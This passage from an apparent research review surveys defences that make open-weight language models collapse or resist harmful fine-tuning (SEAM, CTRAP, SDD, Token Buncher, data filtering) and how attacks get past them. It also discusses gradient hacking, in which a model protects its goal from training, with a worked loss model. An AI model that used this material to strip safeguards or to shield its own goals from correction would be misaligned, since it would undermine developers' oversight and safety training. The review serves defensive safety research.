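The main experiments used the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained it with SEAM for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful questions and answers from the public BeaverTails collection, the GPT-4o refusals, and 4,000 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca. They compared SEAM with earlier defences including TAR, RepNoise and Vaccine. They then ran five fine-tuning attacks that differed only in learning rate, using harmful examples that were not in SEAM's training data.

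A classifier scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. General ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores roughly 25%.

| Attack | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, unprotected | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| Second-weakest | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| Second-strongest | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
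| Strongest | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The weakest attack raised the unprotected model's harmfulness to 47.3 and left the SEAM model's at 2.6. After the second-weakest attack, the SEAM model still wrote fluent refusals but had already lost eight points of general ability. After the second-strongest attack, its answers were strings of "the", "to" and "you" mixed with punctuation. Most of the models with other defences became much more harmful under the stronger attacks and largely kept their general ability.

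The self-destruct term appears to be what ruins the model. When Wang and colleagues left it out, attacks hardly affected general ability. When they kept it at a hundredth of its usual weight, the second-strongest attack produced what an attacker wants, a harmful but still capable model, with a harmfulness of 67.5 and a general ability of 47.3. These comparisons are more convincing than the paper's plots of the gradients, which leave out the direction of greatest variation because harmful and ordinary gradients differ there in every model, protected or not.

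TAR's models also lost their general ability in attacks that they withstood, probably because the first updates were too large. Large updates are a less likely explanation for SEAM, since attacks with a far smaller learning rate also reduced its general ability to about 25% when they ran long enough. However, the researchers give no figures for an unprotected model after equally long runs, and part of the damage may come from training repeatedly on the same few examples.

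Harmless fine-tuning worked about as well on the SEAM model as on an unprotected one. After training on school mathematics problems, the SEAM model answered 17.3% of the test problems correctly, and the unprotected model answered 18.8%. On judging the tone of film reviews, the SEAM model scored 94.4% and the unprotected model 94.0%. Their scores were within 1.5 points of each other on mathematics, medicine and law questions from MMLU. Training the SEAM model on harmless questions that sound dangerous didn't trigger the collapse either. These results are much better evidence of selectivity than TAR's improvement in economics, because they cover more tasks and include a comparison with an unprotected model.

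### The middle ground

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its general ability is above 30%. They report that none of their main attacks on Llama-2 compromised the model. But three results elsewhere in their paper meet both conditions.

| Test | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, kinds of harm SEAM had not trained on | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
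| Llama 3 model, three billion weights | 77.4 | 17.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3 model, eight billion weights | 78.0 | 12.6 | 35.5 |

SEAM was still far less harmful than the unprotected model in all three tests, and several other results lie between 9 and 10, so the conclusion depends heavily on the chosen cutoff. But the results suggest that some middle ground exists, and an attacker who can start again from a fresh copy can keep looking for it.

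The harmfulness score can also overstate harm. One attack on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model left it with a score of 52.5, although its general ability had fallen to chance. Wang and colleagues explain that the answers behind such scores contain no useful information. In a separate check on Llama-2, GPT-4o classified at most 2% of the SEAM model's answers as harmful after any of the five attacks.

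SEAM also reduced general ability more on newer models. Before any attack, the drop was less than a point on Llama-2, but on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model it was from 61.5% to 55.2%.

The researchers also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, in separate runs with ordinary data, harmful data and a mixture of both. Its general ability score started at 24.5% and ended between 24.9% and 25.8%. A freshly initialized language model would probably also score near chance after so little training, so the result suggests that the collapse removed the benefit of pre-training. It doesn't show whether gradient descent was stuck. An attacker who has kept the original file has little need to repair the collapsed model.

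A SEAM model collapses only when someone trains it on harmful data. Much of the harmful knowledge stays in the model, so anyone who can bring it out without following the harmful gradient avoids the collapse. Wang and colleagues report that one way of altering the weights without fine-tuning got past the SEAM model's refusals on 98% of harmful requests, almost the same as for the unprotected model. Extra refusal training lowered this to 36%. In outside tests on an eight-billion-parameter SEAM model, Kuo and colleagues found that methods without fine-tuning succeeded on over 70% of requests in each of three benchmarks, counting the best of many attempts.

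### CTRAP

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Llama-2-7B models that had gone through different kinds of unlearning, one of them RepNoise. Both became harmful more slowly than an unprotected model at first, but after 400 steps they were about as harmful. Yi and colleagues argue that a capable model can always use its general ability to relearn what a developer has removed. They therefore propose making the model lose that general ability during harmful fine-tuning.

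CTRAP again uses the two loops of meta-learning. The inner loop takes one step of harmful fine-tuning, from the starting weights θ to θ′. The outer loop trains θ to behave well and θ′ to answer every ordinary prompt with the single word "error". This differs from MLAC, whose outer loop rewards failure on the harmful task.

On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the largest attack raised the share of harmful answers to 65.5% without protection, 58.0% with the next-best defence and 11.3% with CTRAP. Averaged over all attacks and three models, the share was 25.1% without protection and 4.0% with CTRAP. After fine-tuning on harmless tasks, the accuracy of models protected by CTRAP was on average within a point of that of unprotected models. A sample answer from a collapsed model begins normally and then repeats "error" hundreds of times.

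The main experiments counted harmful answers but didn't test general ability after the attacks, so it is hard to judge how complete the collapse was. The collapse loss should be low when a model says only "error", yet the paper describes it as rising when the trap goes off. The graph may plot the loss with the opposite sign.

How well CTRAP works also depends on the size of the simulated step. In one test, 2.2% of answers were harmful at the standard size, compared with 8.4% at half that size and 10.8% at five times it. A trap tuned to one kind of step may not trigger under a different kind of training, and an outside test of CTRAP with reinforcement learning also suggests this.

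### SDD

Self-Degraded Defense (*SDD*; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the simplest of these designs, with no inner loop and no comparison of gradients. The researchers paired about 8,000 harmful questions with good answers to something else, so a request for help with bullying might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. They checked that each answer was unrelated to its question, then trained the model on the pairs in the usual way.

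An attacker who fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers has to make its existing answers to those questions less likely. Chen and colleagues argue that because the existing answers are well written, the attack will reduce the model's ability to write well about anything. This doesn't obviously follow, because a model could become less likely to answer a question about bullying with a biography and still write a good biography when asked for one. The paper's theorem proves a loss of general ability only under some conditions and in a simplified model of a network, so the case for SDD depends on its experiments.

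After the researchers fine-tuned both models on 100 harmful examples, 80.0% of the unprotected Llama-2 chat model's answers received the highest harm rating, compared with none of the SDD model's. The SDD model's MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning, and rose to 49.1% after harmless fine-tuning. But the researchers don't report how the same harmful training changed an unprotected model's MMLU score, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to SDD.

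The harm ratings also seem to come from a small test. SDD's results on the version of Llama-2 without chat training, such as 15.1% and 21.2%, correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 33. If the chat model was also tested on 33 prompts, its true rate could be as high as about 9% even though it scored zero.

### Token Buncher

The three designs above are meant to resist supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies harmful answers for the model to imitate. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a defence against harmful reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a second program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

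Reinforcement learning can learn only from differences between answers. In a common version called GRPO, the weight of each answer in the update is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the scores. If the model gives the same answer every time, all the scores are equal and there is nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues prove a more general limit,

‖∇J‖ ≤ C√H

where J is the attacker's objective, H is the entropy of the model's answers and C is a constant. When entropy falls to a hundredth of its former value, the upper limit on the gradient falls to a tenth. TAR pushes entropy as high as possible to keep an attacker's loss up, but against reinforcement learning the useful direction is down.

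Feng and colleagues first trained the model only to have low entropy on a set of harmful questions. After an attack, 36.5% of its answers on one benchmark were harmful, compared with 45.8% without protection. The low entropy hadn't carried over to all of the attacker's questions, and the model could still learn from the few answers that varied. GRPO makes this worse because its formula gives answers scored 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 the same weights in the update as answers scored 1, 0, 0 and 0. An unusual answer therefore has its full effect however little better it is. Like the two-weight network near the origin, a model with almost no entropy resists training only for a while.

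The finished method therefore makes two changes. It uses reinforcement learning to reward low entropy, so that the model also trains on answers it would rarely give. When the question is harmful, it also adds a little random noise to the probabilities of unlikely words. The noise has no effect while those words stay unlikely, but if an attacker's training makes them more likely, the noise grows and the answers turn into gibberish.

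Across three models and four kinds of reinforcement learning, Token Buncher reduced harmfulness after attacks by 52.4% on average and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by only 0.3%. On questions that require hazardous expert knowledge, models did worse after an attack than before it.

In the same experiments, RepNoise reduced harmfulness by 2.7% and CTRAP by 10.1%. Outside researchers ran this test of CTRAP, but they have a rival method, and CTRAP's developers never claimed that it would stop reinforcement learning. The result, like the earlier effect of the step size, suggests that CTRAP's collapse is specific to a particular kind of training.

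### Deterring a person and stopping gradient descent

In most of these designs, gradient descent can still change the weights. CTRAP's curves show the loss on harmful text falling during an attack, so gradient descent is making progress on its task. General ability can fall from 50.8% to 25.8% only if the weights have changed a great deal. The model loses its refusals along with everything else it could do. Token Buncher is the exception because low entropy weakens the gradient itself, but the noise takes effect only once the attack has started to change the model.

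Someone who wants a working model for harmful purposes may give up when they see that the collapsed model produces gibberish. Gradient descent includes no such check on the model's output. It follows the slope of the loss it is given, and an attacker's loss contains only harmful examples.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* discusses a similar-sounding idea, that a model might protect its goal from training by performing well only as long as the goal stays intact, as in Hubinger's example of gradient hacking. For this to work, the training loss must rise as the goal begins to change, so that gradient descent reverses the change without any human having to be discouraged.

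Let x be how far the goal has moved. Suppose that training would normally lower the loss by a for each unit of movement, and that the model's conditional failure adds a penalty P(x). The loss is then

L(x) = −ax + P(x)

If the penalty grows smoothly, as P = kx²/2, the slope is −a + kx, and gradient descent stops at x = a/k. With a = 1 and k = 100, the goal moves by only 0.01. Gradient descent settles there only if its steps are small enough. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the stopping point grows ninefold with each step, so training ruins the model instead of leaving it nearly unchanged.

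Now suppose the penalty is zero until x reaches some threshold, and the model then fails completely. The slope is −a all the way to the threshold, so it gives gradient descent no information about the penalty ahead. Beyond the threshold the loss is much higher, but the slope is still −a, so gradient descent continues in the same direction. A payment terminal's switch also imposes its penalty all at once, but it deters thieves because they know about it in advance. For conditional performance to protect a goal from gradient descent, the penalty has to begin with the first small change.

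SEAM penalises harmful fine-tuning from the first step, because the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses oppose each other. But the penalty is a rise in the ordinary loss, which an attacker using only harmful data isn't minimising. The attacker's own loss still falls with every small enough step down its gradient, as any loss does.

The picture changes when the training data is mixed, because the loss then includes ordinary performance as well. If a share p of the data is harmful, the gradient is

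p·g_a + (1 − p)·g_b

If the two gradients were exactly opposite and equally long, training with p = 0.2 would follow the ordinary gradient at 60% of its strength and raise the harmful loss. At p = 0.5 they would cancel, and training would change nothing. Real gradients won't be so exactly matched, but Wang and colleagues tested mixed data. When a fifth of it was harmful, the unprotected model reached a harmfulness of 76.6 and the SEAM model only 9.5. The SEAM model's general ability stayed at 50.8%, so it had resisted the harmful part of the training without collapsing. When they instead added a term for ordinary performance to the attacker's loss, harmfulness again stayed below 10, with general ability at about 44%.

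Of the experiments on these designs, these two come closest to what Carlsmith describes, because training was also minimising a loss that opposed harmful learning. They don't establish that this opposition is why harmful learning failed, because SEAM's unlearning term makes harmful answers harder to learn anyway, and Wang and colleagues didn't report a mixed-data test without the self-destruct term. They also didn't check whether the weights behind the refusals stayed in place, or whether training would restore them after a small disturbance. In a model whose performance depends on its goal, training would have to preserve and restore the goal itself in this way, but none of the four designs has a goal to protect.

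## Resistance that arises without an outer loop

The networks described so far resisted fine-tuning because they were trained to, but fine-tuning can also go badly on networks that weren't. Some no longer learn well after a long series of tasks, some lose old skills as soon as they learn anything new, and some drift back towards their earlier behaviour. Others are slow to learn a subject because their developers kept it out of the training data.

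### Networks that gradually stop learning

Pope's network couldn't learn a sine curve because every unit in one of its layers had gone silent. Ordinary training can also silence units, a few at a time. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). The networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, which the researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it has already learned.

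One test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers paired the classes, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. The tasks therefore didn't get harder over time. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates they did worse.

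In a second test, an 18-layer network learned to classify CIFAR-100 images, adding five classes at a time until it had all 100. Because more classes make the task harder, the researchers compared the network at each stage with a fresh one trained on the same classes. The old network was more accurate at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's. Forgetting can't explain this result, because the old network kept training on the earlier classes too. It also had skip connections, so the problem isn't limited to plain networks like Pope's.

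The most severe failure was in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learning to walk improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every time, although the task had never changed.

Dohare and colleagues found that in networks that had lost plasticity, many units had become dormant, the weights had grown, and the remaining units had become more alike. Each change could plausibly slow learning. Dormant units and large weights were also the two suspected causes in Pope's network, and near-duplicate units give a network fewer distinct features to build on.

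The remedies are better evidence for this explanation than the correlations. The researchers' own method, continual backpropagation, occasionally gives the least-used units fresh random weights. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, it replaced about one of the 512 units every 200 steps, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. A penalty on large weights also worked in the ImageNet test, where the network was still improving after 5,000 tasks. This somewhat weakens the paper's claim that only methods that keep adding diversity preserve plasticity indefinitely, because the penalty adds none. But the CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity despite having a small penalty of this kind from the start.

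It's unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of language models would be too expensive, and that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. A language model usually goes through a few stages of training, not 2,000. In another test, with handwritten digits, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some.

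The loss also seems to be general. In the CIFAR-100 test, the network's accuracy on a class didn't depend on when it had first seen that class, so the decline wasn't concentrated in the classes added later.

### Longer pretraining and more fragile weights

Developers often pretrain small language models on far more text than is compute-efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report that the extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions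 than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard tests. Its overall performance was at the level of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion.

The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, though the loss is only two or three per cent. In OLMo-1B, it appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. They didn't see it in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per weight. If the effect depends on the ratio of tokens to weights, the larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens to show it. It may not depend on that ratio, though, and Springer and colleagues leave open whether larger models would show the effect with more text.

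The copies of OLMo-1B came from a single training run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later copies had also trained at lower rates. To remove this confound, the researchers trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer.

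A lower learning rate limits the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each new task, long pretraining eventually made the model worse at the new task in two of six cases and worse at predicting ordinary text in four. After long pretraining, fine-tuning still mostly succeeded at the new task but did more damage to the model's other abilities.

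Springer and colleagues also analyze a simplified linear network that learns the features of its pretraining data one after another, as in the model of Saxe and colleagues. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the pretraining data and 3 in the fine-tuning data, and the loss is the squared error. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, the feature's strength in the network is 0, and fine-tuning leaves it there, just as gradient descent leaves the two-weight network at a = b = 0. If the network has already learned the feature, fine-tuning moves its strength from 1 to 3.

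| Network | Strength after fine-tuning | Loss on pretraining data | Loss on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before learning the feature | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Learned the feature | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The longer-trained network does worse on the old data, as the researchers intended to show. But it learns the new task perfectly, while the shorter-trained network doesn't learn it at all. In this model, longer pretraining makes the network easier to change, which is almost the opposite of gradient resistance. The theory also doesn't explain why OLMo-1B got worse at following instructions, the task it was fine-tuned on.

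Another paper, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), attributes the fragility to curvature. As in the one-weight example at the start, gradient descent overshoots and diverges if the learning rate times the curvature is above 2. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, but below 200 at 0.01. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the model can move into more sharply curved places. The paper tested saved copies of five language models by adding noise to their weights and found that the models became more sensitive to it during pretraining. The timing of the increase suggests that the falling learning rate was a cause.

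The learning rate probably doesn't explain everything, because all of Springer and colleagues' small models finished training at a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained longer were more fragile. But a longer run also spends more steps at low rates, so the two explanations are compatible. Either way, an overtrained model resembles the two-weight network with a steep starting point, where a large step does damage that a small one avoids.

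### The pull back towards pretraining

Safety training is easy to undo by fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that a language model is elastic, like a spring, with pretraining setting its resting length and later training stretching it. They distinguish resistance, a tendency to keep the pretrained behaviour, from rebound, a tendency to return to that behaviour faster the further the model has moved from it.

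The test for resistance used three Llama models, fine-tuned on three datasets and saved at three successive stages. An earlier stage was then trained on answers written by a later one, and a later stage on answers written by an earlier one. If the models are elastic, returning to an earlier stage should be easier than moving to a later one, so the training loss should be lower when going back.

The loss was lower on the reverse path than on the forward path in all 27 comparisons. The differences ranged from 0.1719 against 0.1721 to 0.227 against 0.323. The results table doesn't show how much the loss varied between runs, so the smallest differences may be noise. The two directions also used different texts, and a model's answers may become harder to predict as fine-tuning proceeds, which alone would raise the loss on the forward path. The consistency of the results suggests a real difference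 between the two directions, but doesn't show that elasticity causes it.

The rebound experiment is more direct. The researchers trained models to write positive film reviews, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative reviews. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews wrote the most positive text at first, but lost this tendency fastest. After the initial drop, the decline slowed and levelled off. The same happened when the first stage taught safe answers and the second taught unsafe ones. The effect was stronger in larger models, from half a billion to seven billion weights, and in copies of a small model pretrained on more text.

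Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a sign that the model had nearly returned to its pretrained behaviour. But the second stage trained on negative reviews, which would push the model towards negative text even if it had no tendency to return to that behaviour. A better test of this tendency would be to fine-tune on something unrelated to sentiment and see whether the model still stopped writing positive reviews.

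Their theoretical explanation treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model of limited size compressing a large dataset and a small one prioritizes the large one, because that saves more space overall. When the model is then trained on a third dataset, its fit to each of the first two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety training used 10 million, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 100,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

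The theorem assumes that the model is the best joint compressor of all three datasets. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and fine-tuning no longer uses the pretraining text, so nothing in the loss rewards the model for returning to it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how gradient descent would produce the pull, even if the pull is real. Ji and colleagues list their assumption about the data distribution as the main theoretical limitation, and say that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

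The theorem also fits poorly with the results on overtraining. It implies that a given amount of fine-tuning should disturb a model's fit to its pretraining data less when the pretraining dataset is larger. Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning small models disturbed this fit more after longer pretraining. The two groups used different models and measures, and a model could return to its old style of answering while losing some of its old skill. But the spring analogy alone doesn't predict that pretrained abilities will become more fragile.

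A later paper, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), extends the idea to individual training examples and proposes that the ones with large gradients pull a model back the most. It builds on the elasticity theory and isn't an independent test of it.

Whatever causes the rebound, it doesn't prevent gradient descent from changing the model, since both the safety training and the training that undoes it take effect.

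### Models that never learned the subject

Defences such as TAR, which lasted for several hundred steps in outside tests, try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead tried to keep a model from acquiring it. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For every model except the baseline, they first filtered out text that could help someone build biological weapons.

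The filter had up to two stages. A language model first compiled a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. The first stage flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In the other, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that went into training.

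The researchers tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that TAR's developers had used. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they set aside questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a version that never showed the models the four options together. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this version, and about as well as the baseline on general knowledge and common sense.

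O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens. The filtered models still knew far less about it than the baseline. They also withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, or by a version of it that also trains the model against disturbances to its activations. The researchers left out TAR because it required a lot of computation and had done badly in earlier tests.

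The filtered models have this resistance because they lack the hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly restored that knowledge in the models with circuit breaking, as harmless data had with RepNoise, but it restored none in the filtered models. When a prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it, so they could still read and reason about the subject.

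A rough calculation shows why 10,000 steps weren't enough to supply them. If the filtered documents were of average length, the strict filter removed about 42 billion tokens from pretraining. Many of those documents were probably harmless, since the classifier restored nearly half of the flagged documents it checked. Even if only half of the removed tokens were relevant, the 305 million tokens used in fine-tuning replaced less than 2% of what the model had missed.

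The filtered weights are gradient-resistant on this subject by the definition used so far, but so is a freshly initialized network. Henderson and colleagues' test, which compares a model with random weights, is more informative here. A filtered model would probably fail it, because it has already been trained on English and ordinary biology and so should need much less data to learn the hazardous material than a randomly initialized network would.

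O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about the subject to the filtered training data, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than one with no beliefs about it. At best, the resulting model learned the real facts slightly more slowly than a model trained on filtered data alone, and it often knew more about the subject before any fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught it enough about the topic to guess better.

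Filtering seems to work only for precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had pretrained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that it wasn't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than an unfiltered one. They suggest that a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without learning specific facts, so a filter has little to remove.

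They add that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run many more. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good training data may be the real bottleneck, because the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce.

A later test was less favourable. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared the strictly filtered model with nine other defences. It relearned more slowly than most of them, but in one setting it passed 60% on the biology questions after about 126 steps. The other defences took between 20 and 66 steps there, though they started from a different language model. The filtered model started at 41%, so the researchers probably scored the questions differently from the earlier test, and their result doesn't directly contradict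 the 10,000 steps. Still, it is a reason not to treat that number as a guarantee.

### Whether any of this is selective

The table compares the four effects.

| Study | Trouble with later training | Proposed cause | Limited to one task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues | The network learns new tasks badly | Dormant units, large weights and too little diversity | No |
| Springer and colleagues | New training damages old abilities, and sometimes new ones suffer too | Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights | No |
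| Ji and colleagues | Later training is easily undone | Far more pretraining data than fine-tuning data | No, it favours earlier behaviour in general |
| O'Brien and colleagues | The network learns one subject slowly | The facts are missing | Yes, because developers chose what to remove |

None of these studies found a network that learned other things normally but resisted one chosen task because gradient descent couldn't make progress on it. The filtered models come closest. They were generally useful and slow to learn one subject, but only because that subject takes a lot of text to learn.

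Loss of plasticity is the effect of ordinary training most similar to Pope's result, because it makes gradient descent itself less effective. But the experiments mostly measured average performance on new tasks. If a network with many dormant units had trouble with only some kinds of task, the average could have hidden this.

A bad local minimum could in principle trap a network on one task while leaving it able to learn others. Rosati and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that such minima are rare in deep networks and that finding one on purpose can require an impractical amount of computation. Dormant units can block learning without any such minimum. But a dormant unit stays inactive on every task that gives it similar inputs, so there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would deactivate only the units needed for one future task.

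## Telling masked gradients from real resistance

Fine-tuning stalled, at least for a time, on Pope's network, SOPHON's image classifiers and TAR's language model. A stalled run shows only that one way of following the gradient failed. The weights an attacker wants may still be easy to reach with another method. When they are, researchers call the problem gradient masking, which they first encountered while trying to protect image classifiers.

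### Gradient masking in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input, often a picture, changed in a way that people hardly notice but that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker who has the network can find such changes by keeping the weights fixed and computing the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, then shifting the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. A defence that masks gradients makes them useless to the attacker, but the small changes that fool the classifier still exist.

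In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defences resisted even attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on broken gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly.

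Some of the defences included operations with no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient from a single run was a poor estimate of the true one, or used such long chains of computation that the gradients shrank towards zero or exploded.

One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The developers also trained the classifier on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues used a more useful gradient and reduced this to 30%. The same training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding made the classifier easier to fool, even though the original tests had suggested it was safer.

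The two defences that held up both trained the model on adversarial examples. Their developers had also claimed less than the developers of the other defences. Accuracy under attack was 47% for one and 15% for the other.

The paper lists five warning signs of masked gradients. The table adds the nearest equivalent of each in fine-tuning.

| Warning sign in a classifier | Nearest equivalent in fine-tuning |
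|---|---|
| A one-step attack works better than a many-step attack | A short or gentle run restores an ability that a more forceful run does not |
| An attack without gradients works better than one with them | A method without gradients restores the ability |
| An attack sometimes fails even with unlimited changes to the picture | Training fails even with unlimited data and time |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Random changes to the weights restore the ability |
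| Allowing larger changes to the picture doesn't help | Allowing more steps or data doesn't help |

Each sign is suspicious because an attacker with more information or more freedom should do at least as well as one with less. One of these signs appeared in the developers' own tests of thermometer encoding, where adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the direct attack did.

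Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs of masked gradients might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say that researchers nevertheless began to use the list as a sufficient test, and argue that it can't be conclusive. A defence may show none of the five signs and still depend on masked gradients.

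### From pixels to weights

In fine-tuning, the attacker changes the weights while the examples stay fixed. Some warning signs of masked gradients have already appeared in this setting. A method that doesn't use fine-tuning got past the SEAM model's refusals, a different prompt format brought out knowledge in the first TAR release, and keeping the first training steps stable was enough to defeat TAR.

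Only some kinds of broken gradient carry over to published weights. A developer can't force an attacker to use random or non-differentiable operations, because the attacker controls the program that runs the model. But the weights alone can still make gradients vanish or explode.

The analogy fails more seriously over how much work an attack takes. An adversarial example either exists within a given distance of a picture or it doesn't, however long the search takes. Athalye and colleagues therefore argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not increase robustness. But an attacker with enough data and computing power can always train a new network, so a defence built into the weights can only increase the work required. By Henderson and colleagues' standard, even a threefold slowdown is a gain, though a small one.

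Fine-tuning can also damage the network, whereas an adversarial attack on an image leaves the classifier unchanged. An adversarial example reveals a weakness the classifier already had, but a fine-tuned model may have learned the harmful task from the attacker's examples, so its success doesn't prove that the ability was hidden in the weights.

A reasonable test for weights is whether changing the fine-tuning method restores the ability with little training. If it does, the resistance was masking. If every method needs about as much training as teaching the task to a network that never knew it, the resistance is real, at least until someone finds a better method.

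### Four causes of a stalled run

Gradients may be exactly zero, as nearly all of them are in Pope's dead layer, or just small, as they are near the origin of the two-weight network.

Curvature may be so high that ordinary steps overshoot. SpecDef, a defence that Rosati and colleagues developed themselves, deliberately raises a model's curvature by making some weights unusually large, without changing the model's answers. Fine-tuning the resulting model broke it within about ten steps at all five learning rates tested.

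A suppressed ability is still in the weights, but the model doesn't show it under normal testing. If the ability is gone or was never there, fine-tuning has to teach it, and a short run with little data will make little progress.

The table gives the results one would expect from each cause.

| Test | Gradients vanish | Curvature is too high | Ability is suppressed | Ability is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
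| Larger learning rate | Shortens the plateau, unless the slopes are exactly zero | Breaks the model | Ability returns sooner | Learning speeds up, but still needs data |
| Smaller learning rate | Lengthens the plateau | Lets training work, slowly | Ability returns later | Learning slows down |
| Different optimizer | Helps if it enlarges small steps | Helps if it adapts to curvature | Little effect | Little effect |
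| Noise in the starting weights | Frees a network stuck at a point, but not one with a dead layer | Little effect | May bring back part of the ability | No effect |
| Longer training | Sudden improvement after a long wait, or none | No help while the steps are too large | Little needed | Gradual improvement with more data |
| Testing without training | Uninformative | Uninformative | Other prompts or methods may reveal the ability | Nothing to find |

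Varying the learning rate is the best way to tell vanishing gradients from high curvature, because a higher rate helps when gradients vanish and a lower one helps when curvature is high. The two-weight network that starts at a = b = 0.01 needs 69 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 but only 14 at 0.5, while the steep version learns only at a lower rate.

Suppressed and missing abilities are harder to tell apart. The best test so far is training on harmless text, which restored knowledge in the RepNoise and TAR models but not in the filtered models. A low test score alone is weak evidence that knowledge is gone, because Qi and colleagues found that WMDP accuracy was sometimes unrelated to whether a model had unlearned the subject.

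These causes can occur together. A model can have suppressed knowledge and also be hard to train, because vanishing gradients and high curvature affect how training moves the weights, while suppression and loss concern what knowledge the weights contain.

### How quickly hazardous knowledge returned

The most useful comparison comes from Rosati and colleagues, whose lead author had earlier developed RepNoise. They fine-tuned ten protected models at several learning rates, three times each, and counted the steps until a model answered 60% of a set of WMDP biology questions correctly. These questions were not in the training data. Each run lasted at most 510 steps.

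The table gives the average number of steps for some of the models, with learning rates as multiples of the smallest. Where a model never reached 60%, the figure in brackets is its final accuracy.

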